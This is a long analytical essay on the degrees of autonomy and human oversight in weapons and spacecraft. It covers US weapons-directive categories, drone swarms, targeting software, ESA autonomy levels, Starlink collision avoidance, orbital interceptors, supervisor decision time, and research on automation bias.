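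The answer depends largely on whether anything has kept track of the tanks. If a reconnaissance drone has followed each one, the swarm can still attack the tanks the officer chose, wherever they have gone. Otherwise, the drones have only a stored description of what a tank looks like. They are then searching for a type of target, which the directive explicitly does not count as a specific target group, so the swarm would have changed from a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one during the flight.

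Tan recognises that confining the search to the original area does not help much. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. That area might also contain tanks from another unit, tanks whose crews are surrendering, or friendly tanks. Tan adds that if the swarm's attack then broke the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

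The directive partly addresses what the drones should do. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input. On a cautious reading, the swarm should break off or contact its operators as soon as it can no longer tell which tanks were chosen. But a commander might have intended from the start for the drones to chase any tank that fled, and the enemy may be jamming the radio link the drones need to contact their operators.

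The ICRC's definition would arguably cover the swarm even if the tanks stayed together, because it depends on whether a person chose the particular object to be hit. The officer chose the formation, but the drones selected which tank each of them would hit and when. The American category depends instead on the group remaining recognisable.

### What a weapon can do and what its users allow

The Altius is difficult to place partly because the US defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by how people intend to use them. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets alone, while a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to be used only against targets that people have selected. A drone that can select its own targets but is meant only for targets people have selected fits both definitions. The directive uses intention to decide which weapons need senior approval,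 so a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if nobody intends it to work autonomously in any mode.

Governments have good reasons to classify weapons by permitted use. A test based on capability alone would label some drones autonomous even though their operators approve every strike. Capability is also hard for outsiders to judge because, as Tan warns, contractors describe their products in whatever terms win orders.

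But permission can change much faster than hardware. If jamming cut off a unit's drones and the commander ordered crews to launch the rest in automatic mode, those drones would change category that afternoon without any modification. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon in a way that needs senior approval unless they have it, but the public cannot easily check whether they comply. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that an official declined to comment on individual systems when asked whether any weapon had gone through review under the 2012 version.

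Two labels would be more informative than one, the first for the most a weapon can do alone and the second for the most its users are allowed to let it do. The Altius might then be labeled "autonomous by capability, semi-autonomous by permission". Anyone assessing the risk would know that only an order or a software setting kept a person in the loop.

### Software that finds targets for other weapons

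The US categories apply to weapon systems, but it is unclear how much of the surrounding software they cover. The directive lists pointing out potential targets to operators as a function of semi-autonomous weapons, so it covers a program that does this inside a missile battery. If the same program runs in a headquarters, outside any weapon system, it falls under the exclusion for systems that are not weapons.

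Some American legislators want rules to cover such software. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon how its updated directive would prevent friendly fire, and his question grouped targeting recommendations with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House draft of a defence bill would instead require guidelines for AI systems that support, recommend or "materially influence" decisions about force, without the software having to be classed as a weapon.

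The boundary also matters to the companies that supply the software. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI models in fully autonomous weapon systems. "Fully autonomous" is not one of the directive's categories. If both sides used the term to mean what the directive calls "autonomous", the refusal would not cover a model that only proposes targets for an officer to approve.

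The CSIS researchers would go further and treat the software that runs the targeting sequence as a weapon system. They argue that the directive's test already concerns who selects and engages the target, whatever the machine is made of. In practice, people apply the test to the drone or missile that delivers the explosive, which CSIS thinks is increasingly a mistake. Drones now carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and a single strike by a small drone typically takes three to six people, including a commander who makes the decision. Ukraine already uses software called Delta to combine information from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors and coordinate its drones. CSIS expects such software eventually to choose both the target and the weapon.

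Suppose a future program picks out a truck and sends its coordinates to the nearest drone, which flies there and explodes. The drone on its own is not autonomous, because it did not select the target, and it is not semi-autonomous, because no operator selected the target either. CSIS would close this gap by defining an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or runs as software that commands one.

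The existing rules may already cover the truck example. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which includes both the weapon and the equipment it needs to function. The CCW's phrase about a functionally integrated combination of weapons and components could also cover a drone and the program that directs it. An explicit rule would still be safer, because without one a developer could argue that the program and the drone are separate products.

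CSIS's wider claim, which would extend the directive to any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", is harder to defend. Taken literally, that includes an agent that schedules fuel deliveries or forecasts the weather over a target. Neither agent selects targets, and reviewing them as weapons would take time away from reviewing the programs that do.

Classifying the whole chain as one system could also hide which choices the machine makes. If an officer approves every strike at the end, the chain is semi-autonomous under the US definition, even if software found all the candidates, discarded most of them and left the officer ten seconds to approve the one at the top of the list.

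## Degrees of autonomy in spacecraft

Engineers give spacecraft autonomy mainly because controllers on the ground often cannot respond in time. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so a controller waits 2.6 seconds to see the effect of a command, which is short enough to steer a slow rover. A radio signal takes between about 6 and 44 minutes to travel to Mars and back. A landing there lasts about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, so the craft has usually landed or crashed before controllers receive the signal that it has entered the atmosphere.

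Satellites in low orbit answer almost at once, but only while a ground station can see them. The visible part of an orbit depends on the satellite's height h, the Earth's radius R and the lowest angle above the horizon, ε, at which the station's antenna works well:

cos(λ + ε) = R cos ε / (R + h)

Here λ is the angle, measured at the Earth's centre, between the station and the satellite as it comes into view. For a height of 550 kilometres and a lowest angle of 10 degrees, λ is about 15 degrees. A satellite that passes straight overhead is therefore in view for 30 of the 360 degrees of its orbit, or about 8 per cent. One orbit takes about 96 minutes, so the contact lasts eight minutes. On many orbits the satellite misses the station because the Earth has turned underneath it. Averaged over the globe, one station covers about 1.7 per cent of the possible positions at that height, which comes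 to 24 minutes a day. Operators can add stations or relay commands through other satellites, but few missions have constant contact.

### Four levels for running a mission

European engineers grade autonomy with the standard ECSS-E-ST-70-11C. ECSS is a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national space agencies and industry associations. The current edition, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), has four autonomy levels for carrying out normal operations. The standard does not assign missions to levels, so the examples in this table are matched to levels based on how each craft flew.

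| Level | How the craft gets its instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Controllers command it in real time, and it stores commands only for safety | International Ultraviolet Explorer |
| E2 | It follows a timetable of commands that controllers sent earlier | Aeolus |
| E3 | It starts stored procedures when certain events occur | Swift |
| E4 | It replans its own work to meet goals | Earth Observing-1 |

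The International Ultraviolet Explorer, a telescope launched in 1978, stayed in constant view of its main ground station, so astronomers could sit with the controllers and choose observations in real time. Aeolus, a European satellite that measured winds, carried out stored commands between contacts with the ground. NASA's Swift telescope turns by itself towards a sudden burst of gamma rays, which may fade before anyone on the ground can send a command. Software on NASA's Earth Observing-1 could detect an erupting volcano in an image, drop less important work and schedule another observation.

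The levels differ mainly in how far ahead people have to decide and in how much detail. At E2, people schedule each action. At E3, they write rules for events whose timing they cannot know, and at E4, they set goals and let the craft choose the actions. None of the levels specifies whether a person must approve what the craft intends to do. An E4 craft could send its plan to the ground and wait for an answer, or it could carry the plan out immediately.

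ECSS grades data storage separately. At level D1, the spacecraft keeps essential records during a ground outage or failure, and at level D2 it can store all its data, including scientific data.

### Faults and the return from safe mode

The previous edition, ECSS (2008), defined two separate levels for fault handling. At F1, a craft detects a failure, isolates the faulty part and puts itself in a safe state. At F2, it also restores normal operations and resumes its mission. The 2025 edition dropped these labels but still distinguishes isolating a fault from recovering the lost function.

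A spacecraft can need a high level of autonomy for handling faults even when it follows a simple plan. For example, when a probe fires its engine to brake into orbit around Mars, it follows a sequence that people on Earth wrote in full beforehand, which is E2. But if a computer fails halfway through and the probe shuts down to wait for help, it will fly past the planet, so it needs F2 to switch to a backup and finish the burn.

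Under the standard, designers also choose a number of hours within which ground controllers must never have to react, and the spacecraft must cope alone until then. For deep-space missions, the period of normal operation without contact is typically ten days plus the longest time that the Sun blocks the radio link. Designers of a missile battery can't choose the response time in this way, because it depends on how soon the incoming missile will arrive.

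Controllers keep considerable authority over a spacecraft when they can communicate with it. ECSS requires that they be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually. In normal operation, a function they have switched off must stay off until they switch it on again. The craft can enter safe mode by itself, but it may return to normal operation only under ground control. This works because a satellite in safe mode can usually wait, whereas the air-defence battery would leave the town undefended while it waited for someone to restart it.

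### Choosing a level for each function

ECSS levels describe what a craft can do, but designers cannot choose a level from these descriptions alone. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, Proud and Hart described a tool for choosing a level separately for each function. They objected that other researchers had in effect produced "IQ tests" for finished machines and assumed that every system should aim for complete autonomy. NASA engineers tried the tool on a planned crewed vehicle, the Orbital Space Plane, which had to be able to launch, meet another craft and land without human intervention in some emergencies.

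NASA's method suits the inspection satellite, which must estimate its own position without help but may still need permission for its final approach. A single E level would obscure that difference. ECSS does allow some tailoring, because designers must account for ground coverage and how long the mission can be interrupted.

A more recent proposal, *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025), includes an approval step missing from the European levels. At its level 3, a spacecraft handles faults and risks without operator approval, but submits its overall mission plans and waits for permission. At level 4, it carries out those plans and reports the results, while operators monitor it regularly. At level 5, it sets its own mission parameters and reports when asked. A satellite that avoids debris by itself but leaves its wider mission to people is at level 3.

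### How collision avoidance moved from people to software

In September 2019, two satellite operators nearly had to settle by email how to avoid a possible collision. The European Space Agency (ESA) was flying its Aeolus satellite at an altitude of about 310 kilometres, and SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company, was lowering one of its Starlink internet satellites into the same region to test its engine. US military tracking data suggested that the two would pass dangerously close at 11:02 UTC on Monday 2 September. ESA contacted SpaceX the Wednesday before, and within a day SpaceX replied that it did not plan to move its satellite (ESA, 2019).

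That reply was reasonable when SpaceX sent it. The estimated chance of a collision was then 1 in 50,000, according to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*. On Thursday evening the estimate passed 1 in 10,000, ESA's threshold for action, and by Sunday it was around 1 in 1,000. ESA wrote again, but a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept the later messages from the operator on call. A company spokesperson said the operator would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move.

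ESA decided on Sunday to raise Aeolus by 350 metres and sent up the commands. The satellite fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, about 45 minutes before the predicted encounter. Controllers got the first sign that it had worked when Aeolus contacted them about half an hour afterwards. People made every decision, the last of them a day before the manoeuvre, and could not watch the satellite carry it out.

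The missed messages did less damage than they might have because ESA already knew that SpaceX did not plan to move its satellite. Starlink satellites could avoid collisions automatically, but SpaceX used that function only in operational orbits and had switched it off on this one. If the satellite had been able to manoeuvre without notice, ESA could not have relied on its predicted path. Automation alone would not have solved the problem, because avoiding a collision also required knowing what the other craft would do.

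In 2019, ground controllers still double-checked the Starlink satellites' decisions. The fleet has since grown to more than 11,000 satellites. In its half-yearly report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) counted 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026, an average of one every 76 seconds. The total for the previous six months was 148,696, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

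These numbers are large partly because Starlink satellites manoeuvre at much lower risk than most. Their usual threshold is a collision probability of 3 in 10 million, about 330 times lower than the 1 in 10,000 that ESA used for Aeolus. Such a low threshold is practical because a needless manoeuvre uses only a little fuel and service life. It would be impractical for a defensive gun, which would fire at almost everything in the sky.

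SpaceX argues that requiring human approval for avoidance manoeuvres could now be dangerous. *Stargaze*, the company's account of its tracking system, describes an encounter in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and one whose operator did not share its planned path. The two were due to pass about 9,000 metres apart, but five hours beforehand the other satellite moved and cut the distance to about 60 metres. The system, which uses Starlink satellites' own star trackers to watch passing objects, detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour. SpaceX says the outcome might have been different with fewer observations, slower screening or a requirement for human approval.

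The example is a better argument for faster tracking than for removing human approval. With about four hours left, someone could have checked the plan and approved it. The number of manoeuvres is a stronger argument against requiring approval. Staff who had to approve one every 76 seconds, day and night, would have little information besides the software's own figures, and they would be right to approve nearly all of them.

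### What still goes wrong between operators

When two satellites can both manoeuvre to avoid a collision, someone has to decide which one moves. SpaceX often agrees with operators whose satellites cross Starlink's orbits to divide responsibility by time. The other operator may move its satellite early on, and the Starlink satellite moves if the risk remains as the encounter approaches. The operators therefore do not have to negotiate each encounter, and the Starlink satellite can still move if the other manoeuvre fails.

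NASA has used Starling, a group of four small satellites that plan and carry out their own manoeuvres, to test a more direct form of coordination. It extended the mission to try coordinating those manoeuvres with Starlink's, so that both sides of an encounter were automated.

Many operators do not take part in any such scheme. SpaceX says it encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, but only about half of their operators shared flight-path data, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). In six months, Starlink satellites had about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of a manoeuvre that another operator had not announced. Tracking systems can lose a satellite for hours or days after it moves.

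Shared data can also be wrong. SpaceX reports receiving predictions that a satellite in a stable circular orbit would drop below the atmosphere, and others that greatly understate their uncertainty. After a launch, the US military can take from a day to several weeks to catalogue the new satellites and screen them for collisions. Some operators provide no contact details, so SpaceX cannot email them.

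SpaceX says that Chinese and Russian operators in particular often do not share paths or contact details. But most of these figures come from SpaceX itself, which wants regulators to make its competitors report as much as it does. Victoria Bela reported in the South China Morning Post that the American and Chinese sides had each complained about safety problems from the other's internet constellations.

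### Close approaches, warning satellites and interceptors

Military satellites sometimes deliberately approach other countries' satellites. In early 2020, a Russian satellite followed an American reconnaissance satellite, and the United States has satellites for inspecting objects in high orbits. An approaching satellite may only be taking pictures, but the same capabilities would help it interfere with the other satellite.

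China appears to be practising sustained rendezvous operations in orbit. Greg Gillinger's *China Practices Sustained Rendezvous Operations in a Starlink-Dominated Orbit* (Integrity Flash, 2026) reports that two Shiyan-32 satellites flew close together for an extended period in late November 2026. Gillinger considers this more significant than a brief flyby because a craft has to hold a close formation before it can inspect, shadow, service or engage another object. Both satellites were Chinese, so the exercise demonstrates an ability and is not evidence of hostile intent. The orbits also do not show whether people on the ground approved each step.

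Missile-warning satellites carry no weapons. They detect the heat of rocket engines and alert crews on the ground, who judge whether an attack is under way. That judgement matters because the satellites can be wrong, as Soviet ones were in 1983 when they reported missiles that did not exist. A warning satellite that sent its tracks straight to a weapon would do part of the weapon's target identification.

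The United States plans to put such weapons in orbit. An executive order of January 2025 called for "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept", meaning many small craft that could hit missiles during the few minutes when their engines are burning. The order lists what the missile shield should include but does not specify whether a person must approve each interception.

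The US Department of Defense's general directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They review the design and its intended use, so they could approve an interceptor years before it fires at anything.

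Some interceptors might avoid the senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons used for "local defense" of staffed installations against urgent attacks, as long as the weapons attack objects and not people. The weapon does not have to be at the installation, so an interceptor that protected one air base from orbit might qualify on a generous reading, but a shield for the whole country is hard to describe as local. A related exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed "vehicles", and the directive does not make clear whether that includes satellites. If it does, a supervised bodyguard satellite could qualify too.

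European engineers writing about unarmed spacecraft in the same year specified which functions controllers must be able to disable and what they must restart themselves. Neither the executive order nor the weapons directive contains a comparable list for an interceptor.

### The inspection satellite at each level

In the earlier example, a satellite approaches a dead, tumbling one to photograph it. At E1, controllers would send each movement in real time. The last 30 metres take ten minutes, but a contact lasts only eight, so the controllers would need more ground stations, a relay satellite or a point where the satellite could stop partway.

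At E2, the craft would follow a timetable of thruster firings. This works well far from the target, where small errors do little harm. Close to the target, an error of one centimetre per second in the estimated speed would produce a position error of about 57 metres over one orbit, which is more than the distance remaining, and orbital motion can magnify it further.

At E3, the craft would compare its measurements with limits and react. It could move to the next hold point if its estimates of distance and rotation agreed, and back away if they did not. Controllers could still require it to wait for permission at any hold point. At E4, controllers might ask only for clear pictures of one damaged panel and a minimum reserve of fuel. The craft would choose the route and timing, and might change both while out of contact.

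If the target is a working satellite that belongs to another country, its operators can track the inspector's path but cannot see its level of autonomy or its instructions. They could reasonably become suspicious once the inspector matched their satellite's orbit, since satellites seldom do that by chance. If it stopped at a hold point a kilometre away, they would still have some time to ask questions. If it then sped up by one metre a second towards the target, it would arrive in roughly 17 minutes. From 30 metres, it would arrive in 30 seconds, which is as long as the air-defence crew has to stop a missile.

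A misunderstanding is therefore most dangerous when the inspector leaves its last distant hold point and starts on a course that will reach the target unless it brakes. From then on, its path looks much the same whether the craft is there to photograph, grab or ram the target. An escape manoeuvre could make matters worse, because a sudden burn near someone else's satellite may look like an attack even when it is meant to avoid a collision.

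The level of autonomy affects what the inspector's controllers can do about this. With an E2 plan, they can announce each movement and its time beforehand. At E3 they can announce the hold points and the rules for passing them, while at E4 they may know only the goal. If the other country's operators call during a gap in contact, the controllers of an E4 craft might not know where it is going next. Requiring human permission at the last distant hold point would let the controllers warn the other side first, and the delay would matter little if the target is not about to move away.

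### An unarmed satellite can still disable another

The US weapons directive would probably not apply to this inspector, because it excludes unarmed platforms. In orbit, however, an unarmed craft can break a solar panel, push its target into a spin or block an antenna. The exclusion makes more sense for a drone that only takes photographs, because flying close to a building does not normally damage it. A robotic arm made for repairs could also move a working satellite out of position. In January 2022 China's Shijian-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it to a higher orbit. This was a useful service, but the same operation would have disabled a working satellite.

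The gap is narrower than it first appears. The directive covers non-lethal force and counts space platforms among those that people can operate remotely, so being in space does not exempt a weapon. It would be hard to argue that a satellite the Pentagon built to grab enemy satellites was unarmed. The gap remains for craft built for inspection or repair that could also do damage. Their official purpose keeps them outside the directive, even though their orders could change.

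A test based on capability would cover such craft but also many harmless ones, since almost any satellite that can manoeuvre can hit another. A more practical test would be whether the craft can approach and touch an uncooperative object without a person approving the final step. This would include Shijian-21 if it can dock without such approval, but exclude a Starlink satellite that only avoids collisions.

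### What the Outer Space Treaty means by supervision

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for the activities of non-governmental bodies in space. States are also responsible for ensuring that all their national activities in space comply with the treaty, whether a government agency or a company carries them out.

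A government meets this supervision obligation by licensing a company's satellites, setting conditions, requiring reports and acting if the company breaks the rules. The article does not require anyone to watch a screen, approve a manoeuvre or be able to stop one, and it does not specify how often a government must check. A company could therefore comply while flying an E4 satellite, or breach its country's rules by flying a manually controlled one without a licence.

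This supervision can be distant. SpaceX, for example, reports its satellites' manoeuvres to the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses them in the United States. The company filed its latest figures on 1 July 2026, so the regulator received the totals for early December's manoeuvres about seven months after they took place. The regulator can use such reports to see whether a fleet is becoming harder to manage, but not to stop a satellite that is moving the wrong way.

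This arrangement applies differently to a military inspector satellite, because the government is directly responsible for it and Article VI does not require a separate body to authorise or supervise it. The armed force that operates the satellite decides whether a person has to approve the last 30 metres of the approach.

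## What a human supervisor can notice and decide in the time available

Human approval adds little if the person has no time to find out what the machine is about to do. For an air-defence crew, the time to decide is whatever the equipment leaves over:

decision time = warning time − time to form a track − interceptor's flight time

Suppose the battery's radar first detects a cruise missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, slightly slower than sound. That gives the crew 100 seconds of warning before it arrives. The computer takes 15 seconds to turn the first radar returns into a reliable track, and an interceptor takes 30 seconds to reach the missile, so the crew has 55 seconds to decide. If five missiles arrive together and one person judges them in turn, that person has 11 seconds for each.

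Even 55 seconds is optimistic, because it assumes that the interceptor can hit the missile at the last moment. A crew that wants to stop it at least six kilometres from the town has 20 seconds less. The faster ballistic missile in the earlier example, which took a minute to arrive, leaves only 15 seconds after tracking. A more powerful radar may not help against a low-flying missile. If the radar is on a 20-metre mast, the curve of the Earth hides a missile flying 15 metres above the ground until it is about 34 kilometres away.

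The crew could save time by approving all the launches against the five missiles at once. But if one of the five tracks is an airliner, the crew would approve firing on it too.

Guns like the Phalanx have even less time. A gun that opens fire when the same missile is 1.5 kilometres away has five seconds before it hits the ship. Schraagen points out that these guns will also destroy friendly objects that match their criteria. Crews can disable the guns, but five seconds is hardly enough to recognise a mistake and do so.

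### Interceptors in orbit

The orbital interceptors the United States is planning would have to hit a missile before its engines burn out. In APS (2025), a study group of the American Physical Society calculated the timing for two North Korean missiles, one liquid-fueled and one using faster-burning solid fuel.

| | Hwasong-15 (liquid) | Hwasong-18 (solid) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 s after launch | 30 s |
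| Computer can aim an interceptor | 65 s | 45 s |
| Latest useful hit | 285 s | 165 s |
| Time left for decision and flight | 220 s | 120 s |
| Interceptors needed against one missile, with no decision time | At least 400 | At least 1,600 |
| The same, with 30 s to decide | At least 500 | At least 3,600 |

These figures leave out Alaska and the northern cities of the other states. Protecting them would cut the time available by another 10 to 25 seconds.

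Against the solid-fuel missile, the decision and the interceptor's flight must both fit within two minutes. If someone spends 30 seconds deciding, the interceptor has 90 seconds to reach the missile instead of 120. It cannot come from as far away, so the system needs more interceptors to keep one within reach. The number rises steeply because the area an interceptor can cover shrinks faster than its range. An interceptor with a third less range covers less than half the area.

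APS uses "decision time" to mean any extra seconds in which the defence could check whether the launch is real, what kind of missile it is and whether its own equipment is working. Without those seconds, the interceptors would fire almost automatically. A mistake could be very serious, because many interceptions of North Korean missiles would take place over China, and interceptors that missed could come down in China or Russia.

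Designers of an orbital system can therefore give a person more time to decide by buying more interceptors. APS estimates that allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the number needed against ten Hwasong-15s launched together from about 4,000 to 5,500. At the study's prices, the extra 1,500 would cost roughly $30 billion to $50 billion, although cheaper commercial launches could reduce that substantially. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) already consider space-based interceptors too expensive and too easy to get around. Anyone trying to cut costs would have a strong reason to shorten the time for a human decision.

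### Noticing that something is wrong

Pressing a button takes about a second, so most of the 55 seconds would go on building situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on. Researchers usually divide it into three levels: perceiving the things that matter, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A crew member might see a new symbol on the screen, realise that it marks something descending towards the airfield without sending a coded radio reply, and work out that the object will arrive in 40 seconds. Someone who has reached only the first level can still approve a launch, but has no independent reason to think it is right.

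Long quiet periods make even the first level harder. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one small step each second, and to report the rare jumps of two steps. They missed about 16 per cent of these double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. An eight-hour watch over an empty sky is also dull, and a real attack would be far rarer than Mackworth's double jumps.

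An alarm solves part of this problem, because the crew no longer has to spot the missile unaided. But the computer sounds the alarm only for objects it has classified as threats. If it misclassifies a missile as a friendly aircraft, no alarm sounds and the crew must spot the missile unaided, a task like watching Mackworth's dial. An airliner misclassified as a missile sets off the same alarm as a real attack.

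### How many machines one person can watch

Dividing 55 seconds by five missiles is a crude way to estimate what one person can handle. Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from the time a robot can work acceptably without attention (neglect time) and the effort it takes to put it right (interaction effort, roughly the time spent on it):

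fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

If a drone can fly for four minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes one minute, one person can run five drones. The first needs help again just as the operator finishes with the fifth.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the measure with races in which groups of eight people competed for prize money, each directing up to 18 simulated robots through a maze. Players kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle. The average was 5.1 with robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles, and it rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. A smaller screen reduced the 5.1 average to 4.0. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast as in their slowest trial, players could not keep even one moving all the time. Fan-out depends on the robot, the surroundings and the display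 as much as on the person.

The measure has other limits. Olsen and Goodrich point out that extra robots are useless once the work runs out or the space gets crowded, and that people struggle to remember what each one is doing. The simulated robots also never crashed, so players probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones. The main problem for weapons is that Olsen and Wood counted moving robots whether or not the player understood what the robots were doing, so a drone flying steadily towards the wrong truck would count as a success.

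Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for delays. A drone in trouble may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. They added this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example with the five drones, one minute of waiting cuts the number an operator can supervise from five to three. Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including the waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. Even when the drones were automated enough that the operator only handled exceptions, the prediction fell by 36 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell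 still regard the corrected figure as an upper limit.

Their paper also cites several studies in which people who were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. At Starlink's rate of one avoidance manoeuvre every 76 seconds, five-minute checks would keep about four people busy all the time, so roughly six would have to be on duty to keep each below 70 per cent. Six is a small team for such a large fleet, so the workload alone does not rule out human approval, though the staff would still have little to check the software's figures against.

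A sudden change in the number of machines can also affect a supervisor's performance and workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 coloured drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to their accuracy, but they did worse after a jump of eight or more. They also reported that the work still felt harder for a while after a small decrease. An air-defence crew faces an extreme version of the same jump when several missiles appear on an empty screen. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could report a missing drone by itself. The experiment therefore measures how well people keep track of many objects, not how well they judge targets.

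### Following the machine's advice

A supervisor who notices the right track in time may still accept the computer's assessment of it without question. Because of this automation bias, people fail to act when the machine raises no alarm, or they follow its advice when it is wrong, as operators did in Mary Cummings's missile-retargeting experiment. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the wider research and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

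In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As the machine did more, people's routine performance improved and their workload fell, but they understood the situation less well and recovered less well when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action, which lends some support to Sharkey's distinction between software that lists targets and software that picks one. But many of the experiments used simplified laboratory tasks, and Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the same trade-off in realistic simulations of nuclear power plants.

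Few of these studies involved military decisions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what they were told was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

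People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them better judges of it.

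The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Participants also got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right with no time limit, barely better than tossing a coin, so many of them had good reason to think the adviser knew more than they did.

In May 2025 a follow-up study gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could give the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases and the civilians in 9 per cent. After adjusting for differences such as sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, the predicted rates when the advice was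 wrong were about 8 and 18 per cent.

This suggests that future officers may be less prone to automation bias than the public, which is a useful correction to the gloomier reading of the older research. It does not show that their training is the reason. Cadets differ from civilians in many ways, they volunteered for the study, and they took it three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. They also got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and the statistical adjustment for practice scores may not remove all of that advantage.

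Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of cases, and infer that distrust of algorithms is a bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure looks unreliable. The cadets had 1,180 easy rounds between them, about 524 of which should have come with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

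Both experiments may also understate automation bias in service, because their advice was wrong about half the time and armed forces would not buy software that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. A crew that has seen the computer get 500 tracks right has little reason to question the next one, so it may miss an error. Neither experiment tested errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert.

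### Remedies and the time they take

Displays can show the machine's confidence level. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with pilots in a flight simulator, where a computer advised them on dealing with ice. Pilots who saw a constantly updated confidence level stalled less often and abandoned the computer's advice sooner when it was not working. Such a display takes little time to read, so it could suit even an 11-second decision.

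However, the estimate has to be accurate. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. That would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. A machine that reports 95 per cent confidence because of a false radar signal would mislead its crew in the same way.

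Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong, when the AI explained them. Romeo and Conti, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, likewise warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. They found more promise in designs that make people check the output independently. For example, an air-defence system might display an aircraft's height and speed from a second radar, so that the crew can compare the evidence instead of reading the computer's reasons for its label.

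A forced delay, or a rule that people must answer before they see the machine's advice, makes checking more likely. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs in 2021. The designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective ones worst. In the aircraft experiments, everyone answered before getting the AI's advice, which may be one reason so few cadets followed wrong advice. A crew whose screen shows the computer's label from the start doesn't have that protection.

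Delays are practical only where there is time to spare. A mandatory ten-second pause for thought would use up nearly all of the 11 seconds available for each missile. Commanders in a headquarters can often choose their pace. According to Kahn and colleagues, US commanders in the war against Iran reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to get information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Commanders could use some of the time saved to check targets, rather than using all of it to attack more of them.

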